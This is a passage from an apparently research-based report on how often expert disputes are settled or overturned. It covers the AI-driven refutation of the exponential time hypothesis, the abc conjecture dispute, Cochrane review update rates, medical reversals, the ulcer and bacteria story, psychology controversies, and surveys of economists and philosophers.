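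On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the original hypothesis, which means the stronger version is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October without human input. Both companies had formalized their results in Lean. Both methods can also count how many settings satisfy the rules, which is a harder problem.

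Backurs and Indyk's theorem is still correct because its claim was conditional. But the condition has failed, so the theorem no longer gives any reason to think that edit distance is hard to compute. The failure doesn't show that edit distance is easy to compute, either. The same applies to every result that rested on either hypothesis. Computer scientists have to look for new reasons to think these problems are hard, or for faster methods they had assumed could not exist.

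许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (China Science Daily), reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding, verifying and presenting its AI's proof against a hypothesis that computer science had relied on for nearly 30 years. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first text completely unreadable, so the team wrote a clearer version before the release. They plan to produce a proof that people can read in full, hold an online review before the end of 2026 and meet in person in 2027. Anthropic's paper has a label that lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

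Waiting would probably never have exposed the error. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates how large a problem must be before OpenAI's method beats trying every setting. Even the faster form of the method needs 2^131071 switches and rules, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Each year of practical experience with 3-SAT therefore seemed to confirm the hypothesis, and only a proof could show otherwise. Szeider also checked the theorem that OpenAI had put into Lean and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

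There was never a full dispute over the hypothesis. Some specialists, including Ryan Williams, had openly doubted the stronger version, but everyone knew that both versions were unproved. Many built on them because the results were useful. Judged by citations alone, the hypothesis would have looked like one of Latour's black boxes, and an AI system trained on this literature could easily have mistaken a common assumption for an established fact.

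### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Mathematicians occasionally have a real dispute, and one involves the abc conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985. It concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c, and it compares c with the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. In 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30, which is much smaller than c. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. More precisely, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many examples have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

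In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The proof relied on a theory he had developed largely alone over many years, and few other mathematicians could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that one step in the third paper had a gap that small changes could not repair. The theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and keeps them carefully apart. Scholze and Stix argued that the copies can be treated as identical without losing anything, and that the crucial inequality then proves nothing. Mochizuki replied that their simplification removed what makes the proof work.

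A journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication changed few minds. A small group around Mochizuki regards the conjecture as proved, but most other number theorists do not. In 2024 Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, proposed a way to repair the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected it. At the end of 2025 the two sides still held their 2018 positions.

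The two sides might yet agree to let the proof checker Lean settle the dispute. In 2025 Mochizuki came out in favour of translating his theory into Lean. If a complete translation passed the checker, and its final theorem really was the abc conjecture, the critics would have little left to object to. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki's supporters could blame the translation. Whoever writes it must decide when two copies of an object count as the same, which is what the two sides disagree about. If someone proved the conjecture in a completely different way, mathematicians would know that it is true but could still argue about whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

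## How often do medical trials settle a question, and how often is the answer overturned?

The disputes over the planets, the continents and the galaxies are famous partly because they were settled. Medicine is a fairer sample. For about thirty years, researchers have written dated summaries of the evidence on thousands of treatments, and they didn't choose the questions based on how they would turn out. They have revisited many of these summaries, so one can count how many of the answers changed.

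These summaries are called systematic reviews. Researchers use a stated method to search for every study on a question and, where they can, combine the results. Many reviewers also use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, based on how confident they are that the true effect is close to their estimate. The best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international network founded in 1993.

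Many of the questions in Cochrane reviews aren't expert disputes. For example, one review covers whether a newborn should sit or lie on its side for a lumbar puncture, and few doctors have a professional stake in the answer. The counts below therefore show how often new evidence changes an answer, whether or not experts disagreed about it.

### How often a conclusion changes

*Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the 1998 and 2002 versions of 362 Cochrane reviews. Reviewers had updated 254 of them, and the conclusion changed in 23 of those (9%). Two investigators independently read the old and new texts and counted a change only if it altered the meaning. They did not check whether the reviewers had interpreted the evidence correctly.

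The 9% is a share of all 254 reviews, including 117 for which the reviewers searched again and found no further studies to include. All 23 changed conclusions were among the other 137, so about 17% of the reviews that gained studies changed their conclusion. In a few cases the reviewers had also changed the question or the outcomes, so the new studies weren't always the reason. There was also little new evidence, since the median number of studies in a review rose only from five to six in four years.

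Later counts are lower. Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019), in *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, examined the 177 Cochrane reviews labelled as updated in 2003 and found that five (2.8%) had major changes of conclusion. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, followed 682 reviews from 2010 until June 2017. Reviewers had updated 293 of them, and 204 of the updates combined trial results on a main outcome. Of those, eight changed their conclusion.

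| Cochrane reviews | Updates examined | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 versions, followed to 2002 (French and colleagues) | 254 | 23 (9%) |
| Updated during 2003 (Bastian and colleagues) | 177 | 5 (2.8%) |
| Published in 2010, followed to 2017 (Bashir and colleagues) | 204 | 8 (4%) |

Only 77 of the 204 updates in the 2010 group added any trials. If those 77 include all eight updates that changed their conclusion, the rate of change among updates with new trials was about 10%.

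These figures leave out the reviews that nobody updated. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that 64% of 8,477 reviews had never been updated, although some were too recent to need it. Among those that had been updated, the median gap between versions was nearly five years. Leaving out the missing updates could make conclusions seem to change more or less often than they really do. Reviewers may hurry to update when they hear of a trial that contradicts their conclusion, or they may delay because changing it takes more work. In the 2010 group, updates that changed a conclusion came after a median of 48 months, compared with 33 months for the others, which suggests that slow updating delays some of the most important corrections.

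One way round this problem is to look for new evidence without waiting for the reviewers. Bastian and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis in which Kaveh Shojania and others did this for 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005. The median time before new evidence suggested that a review needed updating was 5.5 years. Important news about safety was enough to count, even if it didn't overturn the conclusion, so this figure isn't an error rate. But it suggests that conclusions look more stable than they are when few people recheck them.

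### Settled questions and stalled ones

Even with a perfect record of updates, counting how often reviews change their conclusions wouldn't show how often questions get settled. Reviewers might write in 1998, and again in 2002, that they can't tell whether a treatment works. Others might conclude both times that a treatment clearly saves lives. The count would treat both conclusions as unchanged, even though the first question is still open.

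Systematic reviews of medical trials very often reach uncertain conclusions. *Systematic reviews showed insufficient evidence for clinical practice in 2004* (Villas Bôas, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2013) classified 1,128 Cochrane reviews available in 2011. In 45%, the evidence supported neither benefit nor harm, down slightly from 48% in 2004. Another 45% concluded that the treatment was probably beneficial, but only about 2% of all the reviews did so without asking for more research. Looser definitions of a conclusive review give higher figures. According to *Conclusiveness of the Cochrane Eye and Vision Group Reviews*, earlier researchers had called 64 to 80% of Cochrane reviews conclusive, though most reviewers still wanted further studies.

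New trials don't reliably make reviewers more confident, either. *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2020) started with 608 Cochrane reviews from 2013 and 2014. By March 2020, 151 had a comparable update. The GRADE rating of the evidence for the main outcome stayed the same in 103 of these (68%), fell in 28 and rose in 20. The difference between 28 and 20 could easily be chance, but one might have expected a clear majority of the changes to be upward. More trials can make an estimate more precise, but they can also contradict earlier trials or be flawed themselves.

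The best attempt to separate settled questions from stalled ones uses a label that Cochrane has since dropped. Between 2006 and 2019, its editors could mark a review as "stable" if they had stopped routine updates but expected it to remain current. Bastian and Hemkens (2019), in *Enough evidence and other endings*, found 507 stable reviews among 7,645 and looked up the reasons, which were available for 505:

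| Reason for the "stable" label | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Reviewers expected little, infrequent or no new research | 331 |
| The treatment had been replaced or was no longer in general use | 60 |
| Another review had replaced this one or was going to | 49 |
| The conclusion was firm and new studies were unlikely to change it | 39 |
| Low priority, or nobody was available to update it | 21 |
| The review used data on individual patients and followed other rules | 5 |

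Only the 39 reviews with firm conclusions, or 0.5% of the collection, look like settled verdicts. Most of the others are closer to closure without a verdict. Even the 39 are doubtful, because in at least 20 of them the reviewers still called for more research on the question they had described as settled. Fourteen had a GRADE table, and only three of those combined highly rated evidence with a statement that no more research was needed.

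The 0.5% figure underestimates how often medicine settles a question. Twenty of Cochrane's 53 editorial groups never used the "stable" label, and one group accounted for 219 of the 507 stable reviews. Li and colleagues point out that Cochrane still doesn't routinely record whether it considers the evidence on a question conclusive. A better count would therefore require reading the reviews one by one.

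GRADE ratings offer another rough guide. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, examined 1,567 treatments from a random sample of reviews, each compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The evidence on the main outcome had a high rating for 10% of the treatments, and for 5.6% of the total it also showed a benefit that the reviewers accepted. For most of the other treatments, the evidence is too weak to show whether they work, so the paper's title goes too far if readers take it to mean that they don't.

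High ratings are even rarer in the care of newborn babies. In *Evidence certainty in neonatology*, Varrio, De Luca and Kuitunen (2025) collected 443 outcomes from Cochrane reviews published between January 2022 and May 2024. Eight outcomes (1.8%) had high-certainty evidence, and 78% had evidence of low or very low certainty. None of the eight concerned ventilation, one of the main treatments for premature babies. Four of the eight high-certainty outcomes showed no clear difference between the treatments.

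By these measures, the share of questions with a firm answer is probably closer to 10% than 90%, even though more than 90% of updated reviews keep their conclusion. This underestimates what doctors know in general. Nobody runs a placebo trial of insulin for type 1 diabetes, so the treatments that obviously work are mostly missing from the sample. Experts may also agree based on evidence rated as moderate under GRADE. Still, Cochrane reviews would provide a very stable answer key for checking an AI system's medical answers, though for nearly half of the questions the correct answer would be that nobody knows yet.

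### Does a high rating last?

If GRADE works as intended, highly rated results should change less when new trials are added. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) tested this on 150 Cochrane reviews that had gained data between 2016 and 2021. It compared each review's first and last estimates of the main effect and recorded whether the effect kept its direction and its statistical significance, meaning it was still too large to be easily explained by chance.

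| Original rating | Reviews | Same direction and significance |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

A high rating does seem to predict that a result will hold up, although 29 reviews are few and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. The lower three levels are harder to defend as a scale, because results rated very low held up about as often as those rated moderate. Someone using GRADE to decide which answers were safe for training an AI system could put some trust in the top level, but would learn little about stability from the differences among the lower three.

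Part of the reason may be that a small, weak body of evidence often produces an estimate with a wide margin of error and no statistical significance, and one more small trial will seldom change that. The sizes of the estimates moved more in the lower-rated groups, typically by a factor of 1.12 to 1.33, compared with 1.06 for highly rated evidence.

Evidence can also be wrong because some of the trials were unreliable from the start. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) reports that Alfirevic and colleagues checked 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and concluded that 95 (25%) were not trustworthy enough to include. Removing those trials substantially changed the conclusions or practical implications of six of the 18 reviews. Eighteen reviews are too few to establish a general rate, and a trial can fail such a check without being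 fraudulent. But six out of 18 is a far higher proportion than the updating studies found, and waiting for more trials would not have revealed these problems.

### Treatments that failed after doctors had adopted them

In a medical reversal, a randomized trial finds that a treatment already in use is no better than an earlier or simpler one. For example, guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In 2009, a trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also harmed some patients.

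*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found that 396 of 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices, or 13%, led to a reversal. The review covered every issue of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and of the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. But 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% led to a reversal.

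Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) used much the same method on three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*. They found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, or 4%. Here too, most of the trials tested new treatments. Among the 495 trials of established practices, 13% were reversals.

Researchers mostly test practices that somebody already doubts, so these figures can't show that about a quarter of what doctors do is useless, or an eighth of what cancer specialists do. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work, and researchers run trials of the 100 that look most suspicious. If 40 of those fail, then 40% of the trials produce a reversal although only 10% of the practices are useless. The reversal rate could also be lower than the share of useless practices, because doctors may be so sure of an ineffective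 treatment that they never agree to a trial.

The list of 396 also depends on which journals were searched. Leading journals favor surprising results, and a referee for eLife, which published the list, objected that three journals are far from the whole of the medical literature. Heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine appears at least twice, because two large trials tested it, so the list covers fewer than 396 separate practices.

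Some of the reversals may be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked them against systematic reviews of the same practices. Reviews supported 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive for 28%, while 20% had no review. They removed a reversal from the list only if a review contradicted it. The reversals supported by a review make up about 13% of the trials of established practices, roughly half the share when all the reversals are counted.

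Breast screening for women in their forties shows how this can go wrong. It is on the list of reversals because of a trial of about 161,000 women, published in 2006. Women invited for yearly mammograms had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the margin of error ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. That left the benefit uncertain but didn't show that screening failed. In 2020, a longer follow-up of the same trial found about a quarter fewer deaths from breast cancer in the first ten years. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40. Experts still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

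The cancer study also gives a rare estimate of how long such errors last. Doctors had used the practices for a median of nine years, and in one case for 50, before a trial reversed them. Haslam and colleagues call these minimum times because they dated each practice from the earliest use they could document. The delay can be shorter if regulators require a trial as a condition of early approval. For example, US regulators approved bevacizumab for breast cancer in 2008 based on a stand-in measure and withdrew that approval in 2011.

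### Claims that outlive the evidence

Experts may keep repeating a claim after a trial contradicts it. In 2007 Athina Tatsioni, Nikolaos Bonitsis and John Ioannidis examined what happened to three well-known claims after large trials contradicted them. One claim, that vitamin E protects against heart disease, came from two 1993 studies, which reported less heart disease among people who took the vitamin. Participants had chosen whether to take it, and those who did may have been healthier in other ways. In 2000 a large randomized trial found that vitamin E didn't protect against heart disease.

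Five years later, half of the articles that cited the 1993 studies were still favourable to the claim. The other two claims were that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease. In 2006, about 62% of the articles that cited the leading papers for each of these claims still supported it. Articles that mentioned the contradicting trials were less favourable, so some writers may not have known about the trials. Others defended the original claim by arguing that the trials had used the wrong dose or the wrong patients.

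Such defences are sometimes reasonable, since a trial in one group of patients may not apply to another. But they make it hard to say when a dispute has been settled. Opinion in the general medical journals turned against vitamin E sooner than in the specialist journals, so an observer who asked only the specialists would have put the end of the dispute later. Anyone who trains an AI system on published articles also faces a practical problem, because much of the new text on a subject may still support the refuted answer years after a decisive trial.

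### Ulcers and bacteria

Few medical disputes have ended as clearly as the one over peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them on stomach acid, and often on stress. From the late 1970s, drugs such as cimetidine healed ulcers by reducing acid, but the ulcers usually returned when patients stopped treatment.

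Some researchers had seen spiral bacteria in human stomachs since the early 1900s. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported that he had found none in more than 1,000 biopsies, and interest faded. His was the most careful test available, but it gave the wrong answer because he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began to notice bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, grew them in 1982 and reported them in two letters to *The Lancet* in 1983. Scientists later named the species *Helicobacter pylori*. In 1984 Warren and Marshall published a study of 100 patients in which all 13 with a duodenal ulcer carried the bacteria.

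Specialists had good reasons to doubt that the bacteria caused ulcers, though there was also some of the closed-mindedness that popular accounts often describe. The bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged, and most people who carry them never get an ulcer. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to show that they cause disease. His stomach became inflamed, but he didn't develop an ulcer, so the experiment didn't settle whether the bacteria cause ulcers.

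Treatment trials answered the question. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported on 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, the ulcers came back within a year in 21% of those free of the bacteria and 84% of those still infected. In 1993 an Austrian team reported a trial in which all patients took an acid-reducing drug and half also took antibiotics. Ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the others. In February 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for all ulcer patients who carried the bacteria.

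| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Warren notices the bacteria |
| 1983 | First published report |
| 1988 | First large treatment trial |
| 1994 | US expert panel recommends antibiotics |
| 1995 | About 5% of US ulcer patients receive antibiotics |
| 2005 | Marshall and Warren receive the Nobel Prize |

The dispute was close to settled about 11 years after the first report, but only about a year after the strongest trial. Ordinary practice changed later. The 5% figure for 1995 comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which also estimated that about three quarters of patients were still getting mainly acid-reducing drugs. Two years later it launched a campaign to tell doctors and patients about the bacteria. Judging the question by what most doctors prescribed would have given the wrong answer even after the experts had agreed.

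The conclusion that the infection causes ulcers still stands. Aspirin and similar painkillers also cause ulcers, and they account for a growing share of cases in countries where the infection has become less common.

Doctors could have run the decisive trial decades earlier. It needed only antibiotics, which were widely available by the 1950s, and about a year of follow-up. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958 and believed they worked. He never ran a controlled trial and failed to get his results into a medical journal. A disciplinary committee fined him in 1968.

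## Do disputes in psychology, economics and philosophy get settled?

Doctors on both sides of the ulcer dispute could examine a patient and agree whether the ulcer had come back, so a trial with a year's follow-up could change their minds. Psychologists, economists and philosophers seldom have a test like that. They seem to settle fewer of their disputes, though there is less evidence about this than in medicine. The best count for psychology covers 13 disputes listed by one researcher.

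### Thirteen controversies in psychology

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt argued that a science advances fastest when researchers design experiments that must rule out one of the rival theories. Greenwald (2012), in *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, looked at how well this had worked in psychology. He listed 13 prominent controversies that researchers had pursued through supposedly crucial experiments, all from cognitive and social psychology, which he knew well. For each, he named an early publication and looked for another that had ended the controversy.

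| Subject | Rival answers | Early publication | State in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and thought | Language does or doesn't affect how people categorize things | 1956 | Active |
| Structure of feelings | Good and bad feelings are opposites, or vary separately | 1956 | Active |
| Arguing against one's own view | People change their minds to relieve discomfort, because they infer their views from their behaviour, or to make a good impression | 1959 | Near an end |
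| Memory search | People check remembered items one at a time, or all at once | 1966 | Near an end |
| Implicit learning | People learn rules, or associations | 1967 | Active |
| Mental rotation | People turn a mental picture, or work from a description | 1971 | Ended |
| Word priming | Activation spreads between related words, or the words act as a joint cue | 1971 | Active |
| Categories | People use features, remembered examples, typical cases or rules | 1973 | Near an end |
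| Altruism | The motive for helping is intrinsic, or extrinsic | 1973 | Active |
| Misleading information | It alters a memory, or is stored beside it | 1974 | Active |
| Judgement under uncertainty | People use error-prone shortcuts, or reason sensibly | 1974 | Active |
| Feeling and thinking | Feeling comes first, or thinking does | 1980 | Active |
| Separate kinds of memory | They reflect different systems, processes or thresholds | 1981 | Active |

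Greenwald gives the average age of the controversies as 44 years, though the dates in his list suggest about 43, roughly the length of a scientist's career either way. These are ages so far, so the final durations will be longer. One of the 13 controversies (8%) reached a verdict within 30 years. That figure needs no correction for censoring because all 13 had begun at least 30 years earlier.

Researchers might have lost interest in some of the others. To check, Greenwald looked for a recent, prominent and relevant paper on each controversy, and all but one of the papers still treated it as active. This is a weak test, because a single paper shows only that somebody is still working on the question. *Status of Selected Psychological Theory Competitions* (Greenwald, 2011), his online supplement, lists the papers, and six of the 12 on active controversies date from 2004 to 2007.

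The list itself has bigger problems. Greenwald chose the controversies himself, without a rule that somebody else could apply to get the same 13. Controversies that last also have more time to become prominent, and psychologists may have forgotten many that ended quickly. The table in the supplement is titled "Psychology's Unresolved Theory Competitions", which suggests that he may have been looking for unresolved ones. Even in a random sample, one verdict in 13 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 36%.

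In this report's terms, the three controversies near an end would count as partial or split verdicts. On memory search, James Townsend and colleagues developed a mathematical method to tell whether people search one item at a time or all at once, and found that some people seemed to do one and some the other. On categories, brain scans suggested that people use more than one system, but one reviewer of Greenwald's article promised "I will eat my hat" if that ended the debate. On arguing against one's own view, the rival camps had stopped attacking each other, though each still claimed to explain all the results.

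### Mental rotation and cognitive dissonance since 2012

The one controversy that Greenwald counted as finished is now a little less settled. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. People took longer when the angle was larger, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Other psychologists thought the mind might instead use a description of the object, something like a list of statements. Both theories could be made to predict the same response times, but brain scans in the late 1990s shifted opinion towards the picture theory.

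Researchers have since studied many people with aphantasia, who report that they can't form mental images. If rotation requires a mental picture, they should be bad at it. But according to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, they are as accurate as other people or more so, though several studies found them slower. *Revisiting the Mental Imagery Debate*, a short opinion letter, proposes reopening the old dispute based on brain scans of people with aphantasia. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* also mentions that these people may use descriptions to do tasks that seem to need images.

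Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, offers a way to keep the verdict. He argues that people with aphantasia lack images of how an object looks, but not images of how it is arranged in space. If so, they could still rotate objects with spatial imagery.

*What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* describes the picture theory as having "largely prevailed", which is probably still right. But it lists objections from 1976 to 2022, including one in 2003 by Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defender of the rival description theory, although Greenwald had found no defence of that theory after 1997. Since opponents such as Pylyshyn kept objecting, the one dispute on which Greenwald gave a verdict barely counts as settled.

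The controversy over arguing against one's own view has become more heated since Greenwald described a truce. It began with an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, who paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those paid $20 did. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In his account, people paid $20 had a good excuse for lying, while those paid $1 could reduce the discomfort only by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

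In 2024 researchers from 39 laboratories published a test of a later version of this experiment, with 4,898 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, most of the students wrote about a rise in tuition fees. Some had to write in favour of it and others had a choice. Dissonance theory predicts that those with a choice will change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Their attitudes didn't change more, but both groups became less opposed to the rise than students who wrote about something else, which fits the theory.

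Critics replied that the students without a choice had still felt moderately free, so the experiment hadn't created the contrast it needed. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that people in nine earlier experiments had felt even freer, and psychologists had counted those results as support for the theory. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data and found that students who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes only if they reported feeling free. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that this is a correlation, and that people who already held strong views might have felt less free and also been harder to persuade.

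The argument was still going in March 2026. In a column reposted as QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the theory and asked why anyone would try to replicate a 1983 experiment that had worked in only one of two attempts. The question is reasonable but awkward for the theory's supporters, because the experiment had been part of their evidence.

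One of the theory's founding case studies is also in doubt. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger and two colleagues, describes a group that expected a flood and began recruiting followers after no flood came. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Kelly argues that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its recruiting stopped.

In 2012 the dispute was about which theory explained an effect, and now it is partly about when the effect occurs. Sleegers and colleagues say that they didn't disprove dissonance theory and weren't trying to.

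### Why crucial experiments didn't decide

Greenwald found that when one side published a result it considered decisive, the other side generally dismissed the experiment as flawed. He blames confirmation bias, the tendency to accept findings that agree with one's own theory and reject those that don't. Confirmation bias is surely part of the explanation, but astronomers and geologists are also attached to their theories. Shapley still conceded to Hubble, because his own theory was incompatible with a galaxy as distant as Andromeda.

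Many psychological theories leave more room to explain away failed predictions. If people don't change their attitudes after writing an essay they disagree with, a supporter of dissonance theory can say they dealt with the discomfort in another way, perhaps by deciding the issue was trivial. Sleegers and colleagues warn that having so many alternative explanations could make the theory impossible to refute.

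The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a similar complaint in the Association for Psychological Science's *Surrogates for Theory*. After several reds at roulette, many people expect black, but after a basketball player scores several times, many expect another score. Psychologists have explained both expectations by "representativeness", a word vague enough to cover opposite results. Gigerenzer is a leading participant in the dispute over judgement under uncertainty, one of Greenwald's 13, so his opponents may not accept his description.

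In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also worked in psychology, argued that disputes in psychology went unsettled partly because of the questions psychologists asked. He listed 24 either-or questions they were trying to answer, such as whether an ability is innate or learned. They hoped to settle each one and move on to the next, but he thought "clarity is never achieved". For example, researchers had published hundreds of papers over 18 years on a finding about how people report sounds played to both ears at once. A new explanation had just appeared in *Science*, and Newell was confident it wouldn't settle the matter either.

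Newell's main explanation was that people can do the same task in different ways. An experimenter who averages their results may find a neat pattern that describes none of them, and a critic can always suggest another method that people might have used. Newell and Greenwald both listed the question of whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once. Townsend and a colleague reported in 2004 that it depends on the person and the conditions, which is the kind of answer one would expect from Newell's argument.

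Newell wanted psychologists to build complete models that could perform a task, to study every aspect of one complex task such as chess, or to write a single program that could do many tasks. He thought artificial intelligence was already making cumulative progress, because new programs could do everything earlier ones had done and more.

### Theories that fade away

Greenwald's list can't show what happens to less prominent theories. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl (1978) thought that most theories in areas such as social and clinical psychology are neither accepted nor refuted. He wrote that theories come and go mostly because of "baffled boredom". In his account, researchers are enthusiastic at first, then results begin to conflict, supporters add excuses, and eventually people lose interest.

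One of Meehl's examples was "level of aspiration", the idea that what people demand of themselves explains much of their behaviour. When he was a student around 1940, it was in almost every psychology journal. By the 1970s some textbooks didn't mention it at all, although nobody had shown it to be wrong. Another example was the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and concluded that psychologists still didn't know how real groups compare with individuals. Meehl held the same view of such theories in 1990.

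Meehl gave examples but no count, so we can't calculate a rate from his observation. But if he was right, many disputes in these areas end without being settled, and a list of famous live controversies leaves them out. A fuller list than Greenwald's might include more disputes that were settled quickly, and it would include more that ended without being settled.

He partly blamed weak predictions. Some theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two large groups almost never have exactly the same average, so with enough participants the difference will be statistically significant in one direction or the other. A worthless theory then has about an even chance of appearing to succeed. Vine and Matthews's prediction about magnetic stripes was much less likely to succeed by chance.

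### What economists agree on

Economists have answered some of the same survey questions since the 1970s, so we can see whether they have come to agree more. In 1976 J. R. Kearl and colleagues asked a sample of US economists about 30 propositions, and 211 replied. Richard Alston and colleagues repeated many of the questions in 1990, with 464 replies, and Dan Fuller and Doris Geide-Stevenson did so in 2000, with 298. Respondents could agree, agree with provisos or disagree.

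One proposition was that a ceiling on rents reduces the quantity and quality of housing. In 1976, 98% of respondents agreed outright or with provisos, and in 1990, 93% did. Most economists would expect the city council's rent cap to reduce the supply of rental homes, but the provisos matter because many modern caps exempt new buildings. The survey also doesn't show how large the effect would be in one city after ten years.

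Economists moved further apart on the minimum wage. The share who agreed, at least with provisos, that it increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell from 90% in 1976 to 79% in 1990 and 74% in 2000. Agreement without provisos fell from 68% to 46% over the same period. One likely reason for the decline after 1990 is a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with those across the border in Pennsylvania. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. Other economists disputed their data and methods, and the argument continues. Someone who graded an AI system's answers against the 1976 consensus would have been more confident than economists were in 2000.

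Agreement grew on other subjects. Geide-Stevenson and Álvaro La Parra-Pérez surveyed members of the American Economic Association in 2020 and 2021 and found more consensus on many propositions than in 1990, 2000 or 2011. Economists had become more supportive of using government spending and taxes to steer the economy, and of policies that reduce income inequality. The first change may be partly due to the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks cut interest rates almost to zero and governments had to rely more on spending. The second is partly a change in values, which no data could confirm or refute.

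The surveys are an imperfect way to count verdicts because each one reached a different group of economists, and only about a third of those invited to the early surveys replied. Rising agreement could mean that opponents changed their minds, or that they retired and younger economists took their place.

### What philosophers agree on

Philosophers' views have shifted even less. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. The first survey had 931 respondents from 99 leading departments, and the second had 1,785 from a broader group. The figures for each answer include respondents who accepted it or leaned towards it.

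| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The external world exists and people can know about it | 82% | 80% |
| God does not exist | 73% | 67% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| There are moral facts | 56% | 62% |
| The mind is physical | 56% | 52% |

Some of the differences may come from the change in who took part. Still, there is little sign of convergence. The largest majority on any of the 30 questions in 2009 was 82%. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, but philosophers have debated several of these questions for centuries.

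In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers used the 2009 results to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions of their subject, because they are still divided on most of them. He contrasts this with the natural sciences and mathematics, where experts have answered many of the big questions of a century ago.

He still sees some progress in philosophy, since philosophers have drawn useful distinctions and learned which positions fit together. But they can rarely force agreement by argument, because an opponent who dislikes the conclusion can reject one of the premises, and philosophers have few independent ways to show that a premise is true. Both sides end up with more sophisticated versions of their original views.

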